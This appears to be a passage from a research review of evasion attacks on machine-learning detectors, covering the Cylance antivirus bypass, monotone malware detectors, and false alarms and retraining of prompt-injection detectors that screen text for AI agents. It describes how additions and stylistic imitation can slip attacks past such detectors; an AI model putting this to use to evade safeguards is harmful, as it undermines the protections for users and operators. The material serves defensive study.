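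Removing features can also reduce detection, as it did when Jorgensen and colleagues made a spam filter ignore words typical of legitimate mail. Ashkenazy expected a similar trade-off. He told Vice that the bias toward games was "there for a reason", and that retraining without losing accuracy or causing more false alarms could not be simple. Permeh expected retraining to be quick. Cylance announced its repairs three days after the disclosure but published no detection or false-alarm rates from before and after, so there is no way to tell whether the repairs led to the trade-off Ashkenazy expected.

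None of the three repairs, as Cylance described them, changed the allow-list. Ashkenazy had told SearchSecurity that a thorough solution would probably mean removing the list or giving it less weight, and also making the model rely much less on text.

Cylance told CERT/CC that it had "fully remediated" the vulnerability. CERT/CC agreed that the patch should stop attacks that used Skylight's particular data and make similar methods harder to find. But Cylance had removed only the features "most susceptible to tampering", and CERT/CC thought the remaining ones "almost certainly" left an attacker enough room to deceive the model, because it was similar to neural networks that researchers had already deceived in face recognition and self-driving cars.

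CERT/CC acknowledged a gap in this argument by analogy. A program file has to keep a valid structure or it won't run, which might restrict an attacker in ways that don't apply to a photograph. CERT/CC knew of no public evidence either way, but it pointed to some evidence that deception stays fairly easy in network traffic, which also has to follow a fixed structure. Skylight's result suggests that file structure is a weak restriction when an attacker only has to add data.

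Two members of the CERT group who wrote the warning later addressed the wider problem in *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (Spring, Galyardt and colleagues, 2020). The paper observes that research on fooling machine-learning models usually assumes the attacker can make only small changes to an input. Spring and colleagues consider this implausible, because someone who can alter a file at all can usually alter it as much as they like. They knew of no secure way to train a model with the standard method, and the only known remedy was to surround the model with other defences. They considered these defences especially urgent for malware detectors, which have to examine files that attackers have made.

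No published test shows conclusively how well Cylance's patch worked. In its September update, Skylight Cyber reported that the method still worked on the product's home edition. Cylance had told the firm that the business edition was fixed, but Skylight could not check this.

### The comparison nobody published

The Cylance case is the closest public example of an acceptance rule becoming a weakness in a deployed detector that learns its own weights. Cylance had patented a mechanism for accepting files that its model wrongly flagged. A game accepted by that mechanism supplied the disguise, and the disguised malware ran on protected machines. The Habeas episode gives firmer evidence of cause, because the effect of one correction is easier to isolate in a sum of hand-written rules than in a trained network.

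Cylance could have done this with a before-and-after comparison of the kind described earlier. It would have needed two versions of the network, one from before it tried to stop false alarms on the game and one from after, with the rest of the training unchanged. It could then have run the same malicious files through both, with and without the game data.

Adding data from a harmless program that had never needed a correction would have been a useful control. If that data worked as well as the game's, the effect was not specific to the corrected game. Cylance could also have switched off the allow-list without changing the network. Skylight's account implies that this would have made little difference to whether the malware was detected, but it might have brought back false alarms on the game.

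## Malware detectors whose score added content cannot lower

Skylight's attack on Cylance's antivirus only added data to malicious files. Other researchers had already fooled working detectors by adding content, and some have since designed monotone detectors, whose harm score can never fall when someone adds content. This rules out disguises that rely only on added content. But a monotone detector must ignore most signs that an item is harmless, and corrections for false alarms often depend on those signs.

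### Earlier attacks by addition

PDFrate was an online service that estimated the probability that a PDF file was malicious. Šrndić and Laskov, in *Practical Evasion of a Learning-Based Classifier* (2014), altered 100 malicious files by inserting content that PDF readers ignore. The files' scores fell from almost 100% to a median of about 33%, so at least half of them would have passed at a threshold of 50%. The inserted content affected the scores because PDFrate searched each file's raw bytes for patterns, without working out which parts a PDF reader would use.

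Šrndić and Laskov needed little inside knowledge for this. They could set about a sixth of PDFrate's features to any value and increase another sixth. Knowing the type of classifier and having its training data lowered the median only a little further, to about 28%. PDFrate's developers had proposed including examples of the expected attack in the training data as a defence. This worked when the attack was exactly the expected one, but otherwise detection accuracy fell below 10%.

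The phishing-page classifier in Google's Chrome browser had a similar weakness. Herzog and colleagues cite a 2016 study in which Liang and colleagues evaded the classifier Chrome used at the time by inserting features typical of harmless pages, but do not give a success rate.

### Weights that cannot be negative

Fleshman, Raff and colleagues (2018), in *Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks*, proposed a simple way to prevent such attacks. Their detector flags an item if

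w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ ≥ |b|, with every w ≥ 0.

Each x is 1 if the item has a given feature and 0 if it does not, each w is that feature's weight, and |b| is the threshold. After every training step, the method sets any negative weight to zero. Features typical of harmless items therefore end up with little or no weight. Harmless items still matter in training because they determine how high the threshold must be for ordinary programs to pass. After training, adding a feature can only raise an item's score or leave it unchanged.

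A monotone detector can't use the correction from the earlier worked example, which gave feature C a weight of −3. It could instead lower the weight of A from 3 to 1.5. The harmless item with A and C would then score 1.5 and pass. A harmful item with A and B would score 3.5 with or without C, which is above the threshold of 2.5. But a harmful item whose only recognisable feature is A would now pass too.

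Fleshman and colleagues tested the constraint on two malware detectors and a spam filter. One malware detector was MalConv, a neural network that reads a program's raw bytes, and the other used logistic regression on short byte sequences. In every test the attacker knew the detector's weights and could add content but not remove any.

| Detector | Evaded, ordinary | Evaded, constrained | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, constrained |
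|---|---|---|---|---|
| MalConv | 95.4% | 0.6% | 94.1% | 89.4% |
| Byte sequences | 100% | 0% | 95.5% | 91.1% |
| Spam filter, 2006 mail | 100% | 0% | 96.5% | 82.6% |
| Spam filter, 2007 mail | 100% | 0% | 99.7% | 93.6% |

The accuracy figures are for unaltered items. Without the constraint, adding seven words got every spam message past the 2006 filter, and four were enough in 2007. The byte-sequence detector failed completely after 41 additions.

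The 0.6% that still evaded MalConv exploited an accidental correlation in its training data. Malicious files in that data were shorter on average, and MalConv fills the space after a short file with a padding value, so the network had learned to treat padding as slightly suspicious. Adding a section to a file, even one made of random bytes, replaced some of the padding and removed that evidence. Fleshman and colleagues suggested a fix that would stop padding from affecting the score.

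The malware detectors lost accuracy mostly because they missed more malware. MalConv's recall fell from 97.2% to 88.8%, while its precision hardly changed. Fleshman and colleagues considered this acceptable because security products usually prioritize a low false-alarm rate. The spam filter, however, lost precision, which fell from 99.9% to 96.2% on the 2007 mail, because words typical of legitimate mail had been preventing false alarms. If the test mail contained the same share of spam as the whole collection, the filter went from flagging well under 1% of legitimate messages to flagging about 7%.

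### When the constraint misses the input

Later work showed that constrained MalConv was less secure than these results suggested. In *MAL2GCN*, Kargarnovin, Sadeghzadeh and Jalili (2022) cite three studies that evaded constrained MalConv. In their own test, it missed 99.92% of 2,000 altered malicious files, while ordinary MalConv missed about 93%. All 2,000 files were variants of one program, so the test shows that the constraint can fail badly but not how often it would fail on other malware.

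Kargarnovin and colleagues trace the failure to MalConv's first layer, which converts each byte into eight learned numbers. A byte's value is a label, not an amount, so changing one byte into another doesn't increase or decrease anything, and non-negative weights in the later layers cannot guarantee anything about such an input. The attack also added harmless-looking code to the program's source code, which the researchers then recompiled. They suspect that this changed the compiled file so much that it replaced many of the byte sequences MalConv had learned to recognise, instead of only adding new ones.

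Their own detector takes as input counts of the library functions and text strings that each part of a program uses. Adding code inside the existing parts can raise these counts but not lower them. With all its weights constrained to be non-negative, the detector caught all 2,000 variants, compared with 40% without the constraint. Its accuracy on unaltered files fell from 97.4% to 96.4%.

Herzog and colleagues also found that constraining only part of a network is not enough. In a neural network for detecting Android malware, they made only the last layer non-negative. An attacker who knew the model could still disguise all the malware it had caught, because added features could lower the numbers that reached that layer.

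### A condition that is sufficient and, in a sense, necessary

Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025), in *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design*, set out what a guarantee requires. Let φ be the step that turns a program into features, f the function that turns features into a score, and τ the threshold. Suppose an attacker can turn program P into program P′ by using some fixed set of changes, such as additions. The detector is robust to those changes if, for every such pair,

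f(φ(P)) ≥ τ implies f(φ(P′)) ≥ τ.

In other words, no allowed change can turn a flagged program into one that passes. This holds if the allowed changes never lower any feature and raising a feature never lowers the score. Every feature in φ(P′) is then at least as large as in φ(P), so the score of P′ is at least as high as that of P.

Gimenez and colleagues also prove a converse, that any robust detector can be rewritten as a monotone one by converting its features into suitable new ones. They rank all possible feature lists by score and use the rank as the new feature, so the score rises with the rank. If the detector is robust, the attacker's changes cannot move a program down the ranking.

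That last step needs a slightly stronger assumption than the definition provides. The definition applies to the verdict, not the score, so added content could still lower a program's score from 0.9 to 0.8 in a robust detector with a threshold of 0.5. The argument works if the ranking uses only the verdict, with flagged programs above the others.

The new feature in the converse is little more than the detector's own output, so the theorem does not imply that a robust detector must give every original feature a non-negative weight. It also does not show how to find features that make a monotone detector accurate.

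The definition covers every flagged program, including harmless ones, so a detector can fail it by correcting a false alarm. With the context-dependent correction in the worked example, adding C to an item with A alone lowers its score from 3 to 0, so the detector is not robust in this sense. But the correction never applies to items that contain B, the trace of the harmful function, so a detector can resist disguise without being monotone.

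In practice, the condition on features is easy to violate. Gimenez and colleagues tested monotone detectors on EMBER, a widely used set of features for Windows programs. Some of these features measure the proportion of a file made up of a certain byte, which anyone can lower by adding other bytes. Insertions into PDF files could similarly move some of PDFrate's features in either direction. Eight automated attacks left 71.5% of a monotone neural network's verdicts unchanged, compared with 82.0% for an ordinary network, so the monotone network was less robust.

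The researchers then chose 40 features that are hard to lower. None of the attacks then worked on either network, but the monotone network was much worse at telling malware from harmless programs. Given one random malicious file and one random harmless file, the ordinary network would score the malicious one higher about 90% of the time, and the monotone network only 69% of the time. In this test, the choice of features provided all the measured protection, and the monotone constraint only reduced accuracy. However, the attacks used no knowledge of the model and each had only 60 seconds per file, so a more capable attacker might have got past the ordinary network.

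### What a detector loses, and what it can keep

In *Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification* (2018), Incer, Theodorides and colleagues measured the loss on a much larger scale, using data on 1.1 million programs scanned between 2011 and 2014. They trained each detector on past scans and tested it on later ones. On average over five test dates, an ordinary detector caught 74.6% of malware and a monotone one caught 61.9%, both with about 1% false alarms. The often-quoted 13% loss is therefore 13 percentage points, or about one-sixth of the malware that the ordinary detector caught.

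The constraint may not account for all of this. Incer and colleagues also discarded about half of the 200,000 features, such as the network addresses a program contacts, because an attacker could easily change them in either direction. The study didn't test the constraint and the smaller feature set separately.

Incer and colleagues kept features that are easy to change in only one direction. For instance, an attacker can make a program import a library function it does not need, but removing one it does need may break the program. They used the same reasoning to keep some evidence of harmlessness. A digital signature from a trusted company suggests that a program is safe, and an attacker can remove one but can't easily obtain one, so they recorded a missing signature as a suspicious feature. A signed program therefore scores lower than an unsigned one, but an attacker still can't easily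 lower a program's score.

Such a signature fits Frankel and Kartik's exception for signals that are hard to fake, but only if the detector is strict about whose signatures it accepts. Microsoft reports that malware makers have impersonated registered businesses to get certificates for signing their programs. Incer and colleagues accepted only well-known signers with at least 100 harmless programs and no malicious ones in the study's data, so a newly created company would not have qualified.

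Running an ordinary detector and a monotone one together, and flagging whatever either of them flags, recovers most of the lost detection. In one combination, the monotone detector caught 56% of malware and the ordinary one 69%. Together they caught 73%, with 1.1% false alarms. An attacker limited to the changes considered in the study could disguise only the 17% of malware that the ordinary detector caught and the monotone one missed. Each detector needs a stricter threshold than it would on its own, because the pair also combines their false alarms.

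Microsoft adopted a version of this arrangement in its Defender antivirus in late 2018. Its monotone models run alongside ordinary ones, and a further model combines the results. Microsoft says the monotone models catch less malware overall but detect attacks that the ordinary models miss because attackers added harmless features. One monotone model was the only model to block malware on an average of 200,000 devices a month. This is good evidence that the approach is practical in a large product, but Microsoft doesn't report the total number of attacks or how many false alarms the monotone models added.

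### MalSets and the problem of adding things up

Herzog and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce this drawback with MalSets, a detector for Android apps. Its input is a list of text strings extracted from each app, such as the permissions the app requests and the system functions it calls.

Many earlier detectors use the same kind of list. Herzog and colleagues show that, in the neural networks among them, the first layer in effect gives each feature a set of learned numbers and adds them up across all the features in the app. They call this sum pooling, and each total a channel. Added harmless features can defeat such a network by contributing negative numbers that cancel a channel indicating malware, or by making many small contributions that build up in a channel indicating harmlessness.

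MalSets replaces the sum with a maximum. Each channel takes the largest value that any single feature gives it. If S is the app's original list of features, o is the list the attacker adds, and r is the resulting set of channels, then

r(S and o together) = max(r(S), r(o)) ≥ r(S),

where the maximum applies to each channel separately. An addition can raise a channel but never lower it. The final layer then adds the channels up with weights that cannot be negative, so the score cannot fall either.

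An invented example shows why both changes are necessary. Suppose a malicious feature adds 5 to a malware channel and 0 to a harmlessness channel, while each harmless feature subtracts 1 from the malware channel and adds 2 to the harmlessness channel. The detector flags any score above 2.5. The attacker adds five harmless features.

| Design | Score before | Channels after | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
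| Sum; malware channel minus twice the other | 5 | 0 and 10 | −20, passed |
| Maximum; malware channel minus twice the other | 5 | 5 and 2 | 1, passed |
| Maximum; malware channel only | 5 | 5 and 2 | 5, flagged |

The maximum protects the malicious evidence in the first channel, but the item still passes if the final layer can subtract the second channel. In Herzog and colleagues' experiments, when the attacker knew the model, a version of MalSets with the maximum but an unconstrained final layer let through 96.5% of the malware it had previously caught.

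MalSets also processes every string in an app, including strings that did not exist when it was trained, by using a general text model that converts any string into numbers. The earlier detectors in the comparison used a fixed list of 10,000 strings, which covered only about a quarter of the strings in a typical app. In the test data, 85% of the distinct strings did not appear in the training year.

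The choice of features matters more for a monotone detector than for an ordinary one. If a harmless app has all the recognised features of a malicious one, a monotone detector must give the harmless app at least as high a score, so it can't flag the malware without also flagging the harmless app. This problem affected 32% of malware with the fixed list and 3% with every string included.

### Thirty months of Android apps

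Herzog and colleagues tested MalSets on 224,965 apps from the Google Play store, about a tenth of which were malware. They trained each detector on apps from 2021, chose settings using apps from the first half of 2022, and measured performance on apps from July 2022 to December 2024. Every month they updated each detector with the correct labels for 400 apps it had been uncertain about.

The attacks inserted as many as 100 pieces of code from harmless apps into each malicious one. The five attack methods differed in how the attacker chose the pieces. The table gives the average share of previously caught malware that detectors with no monotone guarantee then missed.

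| Attack | What the attacker knows | Average share that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Blind random | Neither the features nor the scores | 62.3% |
| Informed random | The features | 82.8% |
| AdvDroidZero | The features and each app's score | 61.3% |
| EvadeDroid | The features and each app's score | 89.5% |
| APG | The whole model | 96.4% |

Even additions chosen at random, with no knowledge of the detector, disguised most of the malware. No attack succeeded against MalSets or the other fully monotone detectors. That result follows from the mathematics, so the test mainly confirms that the researchers built the detectors correctly. The attacks' high success rates against the other detectors are less certain in practice, because Herzog and colleagues calculated how each piece of code would change the features and did not build and run every altered app.

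The drawback is visible in F1, which combines precision P and recall R as 2PR/(P + R). The next table gives F1 in percent without an attack and under APG, the strongest attack. In the last two columns, the monthly updates also included the attacked apps. In the final column, the attacker also tried to keep those apps from being selected for labelling.

| Detector | No attack | Attack, no retraining on it | Attack, with retraining | Attack that avoids labelling |
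|---|---|---|---|---|
| MalSets | 38.4 | 38.4 | 38.4 | 38.4 |
| MalSets without the monotone final layer | 48.1 | 2.3 | 36.7 | 30.3 |
| DRMD, the best earlier detector | 43.6 | 0.0 | 32.3 | 34.1 |
| Monotone decision trees | 23.9 | 23.9 | 23.9 | 23.9 |

MalSets is far better than the earlier monotone design in the table and close to many ordinary detectors when nobody attacks. But the constraint still lowers its F1 by almost ten points, a fifth of what the same design achieves without the constraint.

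Whether the guarantee is worth its drawbacks depends on how often attackers adapt and how quickly the detector's maker can respond. An ordinary detector is nearly useless against an attack it has not been retrained on. After retraining, the unconstrained version of MalSets recovered most of its performance and came within two points of the monotone version, or about eight when the attacker avoided labelling. Lowd and Meek had also found that retraining restored their spam filters. A maker who can collect and label attacked apps every month gains much less from the guarantee than one who can't, although malware that gets through before an update may already have done damage.

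An F1 of 38.4 is also low in absolute terms. A detector would get this score if it caught 38.4% of malware and 38.4% of its alarms were correct. "Never evaded" refers only to malware that MalSets flagged before the attack, not to malware it had already missed.

### Changes outside the guarantee

Monotone detectors protect against additions, but attackers can also remove or rewrite the features that reveal a program as malicious. Herzog and colleagues acknowledge that removal and obfuscation are both feasible but exclude them from their tests. MalSets remains robust if an attacker removes harmless features, since their absence can't lower the malicious evidence. The researchers describe removing malicious features without breaking the program as an open problem.

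Gimenez and colleagues offer a defense against some replacements. If an attacker swaps one system function for an equivalent one, the count of the first falls and the count of the second rises. A feature that adds the two counts stays the same, so a monotone detector can use it safely. Their system learned such combinations from 1,033 examples of attacks, and 96% of its verdicts withstood the test attacks. The guarantee holds only if the examples include every kind of change the attacker can make.

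Packing is a more common difficulty. A packed program's contents stay compressed or encrypted until it runs, so a detector that examines the file may not find the features it needs. Kargarnovin and colleagues list this among the limits of their detector, along with programs that load functions or decrypt text only when they run. Incer and colleagues count packing as a suspicious feature, but harmless programs can be packed too.

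One response is to run the program and observe it. *Monotonic models for real-time dynamic malware detection* applies the same constraint to logs of a program's behaviour, so each new line can raise the score but never lower it. A program therefore can't hide a harmful action among harmless ones. Malware can still avoid harmful actions while it is being observed because, as Gimenez and colleagues point out, it can check whether it is running in a test environment.

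A guarantee that added content cannot lower the score also assumes that attackers have not tampered with the training data. Herzog and colleagues warn that an attacker could add malicious features to harmless apps that later enter the training set, which might make the detector rely less on those features.

### Could a monotone detector judge language?

None of these studies tested a monotone detector on requests to an AI system, so the following argument is analysis, not an experimental finding. The closest evidence comes from Fleshman and colleagues' constrained spam filter, which ignored word order and context.

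Malware suits monotone detection because adding harmless code to a malicious program doesn't make the program harmless. Adding text to a harmful message, however, can make the result harmless. A message that asks an employee for a password may be an attempt at fraud, but a security team can quote the whole message in a warning to staff. The warning contains every word of the original, so a monotone detector that flags the message must also flag the warning. Better training data or more features can't solve this. MalSets reduced the overlap between harmless and malicious apps by processing more of each app, but processing more of the text wouldn't help here because the warning contains the entire message.

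A monotone detector can't use context that makes a text less harmful. How much this matters depends on the kind of harm. Usable instructions for making a dangerous substance remain usable when a story surrounds them, so a score unaffected by the story would be appropriate. For threats, fraud and harassment, it matters whether the writer is making the statement, reporting it or asking how to respond to it, so a detector needs that context to avoid false alarms.

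Language models also pose a technical obstacle. They interpret each word in light of the words around it, so added text can change the numbers a model computes for all the other words. Non-negative weights in the final layer would therefore guarantee little, as in the Android network that had only its last layer constrained. A detector's maker could restore the guarantee for added passages by scoring each passage separately and using the highest score, much as Jorgensen and colleagues did with segments of email. But this method might miss harm that depends on several passages together.

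Long documents would also cause more false alarms. If each harmless passage has an independent 0.1% chance of being flagged, a harmless document of 100 passages would be flagged about 9.5% of the time.

The guarantee would probably also be less useful for text than for software. Removing a function from a program may stop the program from working, but people can usually rephrase a request without changing what they want. Fleshman and colleagues acknowledge that spammers can change their messages more freely than malware authors can change their programs.

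The treatment of digital signatures may be easier to transfer. A service could be more cautious with users who are not verified members of a research institution, which would reduce false alarms for verified researchers.

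## Prompt-injection detectors retrained on harmless security text

A monotone detector has to flag a security warning that quotes an attack. Prompt-injection detectors usually aren't monotone, so they could learn to tell the warning from the attack, but many still flag harmless writing about security. Researchers have tried to correct this by retraining them on harmless examples. This can remove nearly all false alarms on text that resembles the new examples, with little loss of detection, but it may change almost nothing on other security text. None of the tests below used attacks written in the newly accepted style to compare detectors before and after retraining.

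### Why security text sets off the detectors

A company that builds an assistant on a language model can use a detector to screen the text the model reads, such as emails, web pages and records returned by other software, and withhold whatever the detector flags. Most of these detectors are small language models fine-tuned on labelled examples of attacks and harmless text.

An injection is an instruction addressed to a model, so attacks often contain words about instructions, systems and rules. Security manuals, company policies and questions about protecting an AI system use much of the same vocabulary. Shire and Kim built a simple baseline detector that matches fixed keyword patterns. It flagged 3.5% of attacks and no harmless text in an ordinary test set, but 22.9% of harmless text about security and related topics. Shared vocabulary can cause many false alarms even in a detector that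 has not been trained.

Trained detectors make similar mistakes. The simplest detector that Shire and Kim trained gave a score of 0.85 out of 1 to a request for help making a legal research tool resist manipulation.

### NotInject and the InjecGuard remedy

Li and Liu (2024), in *InjecGuard*, called this problem over-defense, meaning a detector's tendency to flag harmless text because it contains words typical of attacks. To measure it, they found words that ranked much higher in a collection of attacks than in ordinary requests. They removed irrelevant words with help from a language model and three people with security expertise, which left 113. GPT-4o-mini then wrote 339 harmless sentences containing one, two or three of these words, and Li and Liu checked the sentences by hand. They named the resulting test set NotInject.

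Every sentence in NotInject is harmless, so a detector that never flagged anything would get a perfect score. The false-alarm rate is therefore useful only alongside the share of attacks a detector catches. The table gives both for several existing detectors and for InjecGuard, which Li and Liu trained.

| Detector | False alarms on NotInject | Attacks caught |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard (Meta) | 99.1% | 97.1% |
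| Deepset | 94.7% | 91.5% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 43.4% | 48.6% |
| Lakera Guard | 12.4% | 53.2% |
| Llama Guard 3 (Meta) | 0.3% | 28.3% |
| GPT-4o, asked to judge each text | 13.3% | 79.1% |
| InjecGuard | 12.7% | 77.4% |

Li and Liu trained InjecGuard on about 77,000 texts, then gave it every token in its vocabulary, one at a time. A single word or part of a word can't be an attack, so any token it flagged showed that it had learned a shortcut. They used GPT-4o-mini to write 1,000 harmless sentences containing random combinations of the flagged tokens, then retrained the detector from scratch with these sentences included.

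False alarms on NotInject fell from 35.7% to 12.7%, and the share of attacks caught rose slightly, from 76.0% to 77.4%. Li and Liu also tried an existing method for reducing shortcuts. It cut false alarms almost as much, to 13.3%, but the share of attacks caught fell to 65.5%.

This comparison is also some evidence that InjecGuard did not learn to treat suspicious words as signs of safety. If it had, it would probably have missed more attacks, since many attacks contain such words. But the 1,000 new sentences may share other features, such as GPT-4o-mini's everyday tone, and Li and Liu did not test attacks written in that tone.

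The fall in false alarms on NotInject probably overstates the improvement on other text. Li and Liu did not train on NotInject, but the same language model wrote the test sentences and the new training sentences, putting one to three suspicious words in each. On harmless text from other sources, false alarms fell only from 18.6% to 14.3%.

### Later tests of the remedy

Some general safety guards, which look for many kinds of harmful content, do well on NotInject. Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) report in *Safety Reconstructed* that their own guard raised no false alarms, while Granite Guardian and two other guards became more likely to flag a sentence as the number of suspicious words rose. But a general guard can raise almost no false alarms on this test and still miss most injections, as Llama Guard 3's result in the table shows.

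*Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling* added some of NotInject's sentences to a detector's training data, which cut its false alarm rate on the rest from 65.2% to 0.6%. Its F1 on BIPIA, a collection of instructions hidden in emails, tables and other content, fell from 0.770 to 0.730. The detector still ranked attacks above harmless text about as well as before, so much of that drop may come from the new threshold.

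The same paper tested whether harmless text could hide an attack from its full system, which combines several detectors and rules. Adding random harmless emails did not reduce recall, but adding harmless words chosen with knowledge of the model's weights did. The paper did not run this test on a version trained without NotInject, so the results don't show whether the correction created the weakness or changed its size.

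*CAPTURE* (Kholkar and Ahuja, 2025) tested InjecGuard on attacks and harmless requests in six settings, such as travel and shopping assistants. In five of the six, InjecGuard missed at least 98% of the attacks and flagged at least 98% of the harmless requests.

The test's design could explain part of this result. The harmless requests contained suspicious words from NotInject, while a language model had reworded the attacks to avoid such words. A detector that relied entirely on those words would misclassify both groups. But Li and Liu had trained InjecGuard not to rely on them, and in the sixth setting, Python programming, it flagged under 1% of harmless requests. A mistake in interpreting InjecGuard's output is also possible, so these figures are weak evidence about the remedy.

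Liu (2026) ran a more useful test in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, applying 15 detectors to the text that software tools return to an AI agent, a language model that uses such tools to carry out tasks. InjecGuard's developers had renamed it PIGuard, and Liu found that the two versions gave identical scores. In AgentDojo, a simulated environment for testing agents, PIGuard flagged 29.5% of harmless outputs, which would have interrupted 59.8% of the tasks. One flagged output, a short message confirming a password change, scored 1.00.

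Liu then set each detector's threshold to flag 1% of the harmless text in each test. PIGuard caught 95.1% of the attacks in BIPIA but only 2.1% of those in AgentDojo. Its training data included 1,116 texts from BIPIA, though none of the attacks that Liu used in the main test. Li and Liu had also used BIPIA to measure InjecGuard's recall, so the recall they reported may overstate how well it catches attacks in other kinds of text.

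PIGuard's accuracy seems to depend more on a text's format than on the attack inside it. Its training data contained 53 of the 62 attack instructions in another collection, but as short prompts. When Liu placed the instructions inside tool outputs, PIGuard caught 52.1% of the outputs with an instruction from its training data and 55.8% of those with a new one. Removing the field names from AgentDojo's records cut false alarms from 20.0% to 6.7% at the usual threshold and barely changed the share of attacks caught. Li and Liu's remedy had targeted suspicious words, but these false alarms had a different cause.

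Liu's results for Meta's two generations of Prompt Guard show that a detector with fewer false alarms can be either better or worse at catching attacks. The first version flagged 31.9% of harmless AgentDojo outputs, while the larger model of the second version flagged 0.6%. With thresholds set for 1% false alarms, the newer model caught 69.4% of AgentDojo attacks, up from 9.5%, but only 10.4% of BIPIA attacks, down from 36.0%. The versions differ in more than their false alarms, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of correcting for false alarms.

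### PIDS-Bench and its two kinds of harmless text

In PIDS-Bench, Shire and Kim made a cleaner comparison by training the same detectors with and without a set of harmless examples. They also measured false alarms separately on two kinds of harmless text.

The first kind consists of 872 prompts from three public collections, mostly conversations with chatbots. Shire and Kim selected them by topic, such as security, system prompts or the behaviour of AI models, without considering whether any detector flagged them. The second kind consists of 600 "curated" prompts written for the benchmark to resemble attacks. They cover eight categories, including security education, policy discussion and harmless role-play. Two people independently judged whether each of 200 prompts sampled from both sets was harmless, and they agreed on 199.

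Shire and Kim tested seven detectors. They trained three of them: a logistic regression on words and word pairs, and two small language models, DistilBERT and DeBERTa. Two others, ProtectAI v2 and DeBERTa-PI, had been released as injection detectors. The remaining two, Prompt Guard 2 and Llama Guard 3, have broader purposes. The table shows their results before any correction.

| Detector | F1 on ordinary test | False alarms, public text | False alarms, curated text |
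|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.966 | 46.2% | 33.2% |
| DistilBERT | 0.983 | 46.1% | 48.4% |
| DeBERTa | 0.988 | 31.4% | 48.1% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 0.904 | 8.3% | 41.0% |
| DeBERTa-PI | 0.804 | 82.5% | 77.3% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 0.539 | 10.2% | 22.3% |
| Llama Guard 3 (small version) | 0.569 | 23.7% | 9.7% |

The DeBERTa detector had the best F1 but still flagged almost a third of the public prompts. The two broader detectors raised fewer false alarms than the three that Shire and Kim trained, but they caught fewer than half of the attacks in the ordinary test. These false-alarm rates come from text chosen because it might be wrongly flagged, so they don't predict the rate in everyday use.

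### Retraining on 419 hard negatives

Shire and Kim then added 419 hard negatives to the training data. These were curated harmless prompts containing security language, and none appeared in the test sets. They trained DeBERTa and DistilBERT five times with the new examples and five times without, keeping all other settings the same. The table gives the averages.

| Measure | DeBERTa before | DeBERTa after | DistilBERT before | DistilBERT after |
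|---|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms, curated text | 48.1% | 0.1% | 48.4% | 1.2% |
| False alarms, public text | 31.4% | 31.0% | 46.1% | 39.0% |
| F1, ordinary test | 0.988 | 0.989 | 0.983 | 0.983 |
| F1, specialised subjects | 0.960 | 0.947 | 0.889 | 0.862 |

The correction almost eliminated false alarms on curated text. On public text, it made no measurable difference for DeBERTa, and DistilBERT's improvement was too uneven across the five runs to be statistically significant. When Shire and Kim applied the retrained detectors' thresholds to the original detectors, false alarms stayed close to their earlier level, so the gains did not come from a change of threshold.

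The detectors more likely learned features particular to the curated prompts, perhaps their style or typical structure, than the general difference between discussing an attack and carrying one out. Learning that difference should have reduced false alarms on public text too. Shire and Kim repeated the experiment with 100, 200 and 300 hard negatives, and false alarms on public text showed no clear trend as the number grew.

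The public prompts also vary in ways the new examples may not have covered. Some assign the model a role, set up an imaginary situation or tell it to run a command. Before retraining, DeBERTa flagged 59.1% of public prompts with this kind of structure and 24.7% of the others. The rate also depended on the prompt's source, even after Shire and Kim accounted for structure. They did not try retraining on examples from public text, which might work much better.

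A developer who tested the correction only on curated text would wrongly conclude that it had solved the problem. InjecGuard's results suggest a milder version of this mistake, since false alarms decreased much more for sentences that resembled its new training examples than for other harmless text.

### What the retraining test leaves open

For the retrained detectors, the study reports attack detection only as F1, which combines misses with false alarms. It does not report how many attacks that used the newly accepted language were missed.

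F1 on the ordinary test barely changed, so the correction did not weaken detection of familiar attacks much. The small drop on specialised subjects is harder to interpret because it could reflect more missed attacks, more false alarms or both. That test contains 1,000 attacks and 1,000 harmless texts about medicine, law, finance and programming. DeBERTa's drop from 0.960 to 0.947 would mean about 25 more missed attacks if false alarms stayed the same, or about 28 more false alarms if misses stayed the same. The attacks use the vocabulary of their subject, so they somewhat resemble disguised attacks, but they do not imitate the 419 new examples.

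Shire and Kim also assume a static attacker, who draws from a fixed set of attack types and does not adapt to the detector's verdicts, so their experiment can't show whether someone could exploit the correction. The before-and-after comparison described earlier would require testing both versions of each detector on attacks that share the style of the new examples.

The correction applies only to a narrow kind of prompt, which could make it harder or easier to exploit. An attacker would have to imitate those prompts specifically, since general talk about security still triggers many false alarms. But if the detector now relies on their style, that style might be easy to copy. Whether copying it would work depends on how the detector weighs the style against signs of an attack, as in the worked example with features A, B and C. Retraining doesn't have to create this weakness. *Prompt-Injection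 Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* reports that training on closely matched examples reduced false alarms without a loss of detection.

### Missed attacks with scores near zero

Some applications treat a detector's score as the probability that a text is an attack, and take a very low score as a stronger reason to let the text through. *Confidently Wrong* (Biswas, 2026) examined the scores that three released detectors (ProtectAI v2 and two sizes of Prompt Guard 2) gave to the attacks they missed.

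For each detector, Biswas set the threshold to flag 1% of the harmless prompts in one collection, then used the same threshold in every other test. This imitates a company that chooses a threshold on a standard benchmark and doesn't change it when new kinds of attack appear. The thresholds were very low: 0.028 for ProtectAI v2, 0.004 for the larger version of Prompt Guard 2, and 0.021 for the smaller version. The table shows the share of attacks each detector missed.

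| Type of attack | ProtectAI v2 | Prompt Guard 2, larger | Prompt Guard 2, smaller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct injections, from the collection used to set the threshold | 54.8% | 53.2% | 83.7% |
| Injections in documents, with harmful content | 65.0% | 21.7% | 90.0% |
| Injections in documents, without harmful content | 69.3% | 69.3% | 96.7% |
| Jailbreaks, which try to get a model to break its rules | 13.6% | 1.0% | 8.3% |

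The miss rates range from 1% to 97%. At the same thresholds, ProtectAI v2 flagged 46% of the harmless sentences in NotInject, and the two versions of Prompt Guard 2 flagged 19% and 13%. Avoiding false alarms therefore does not fully explain their misses.

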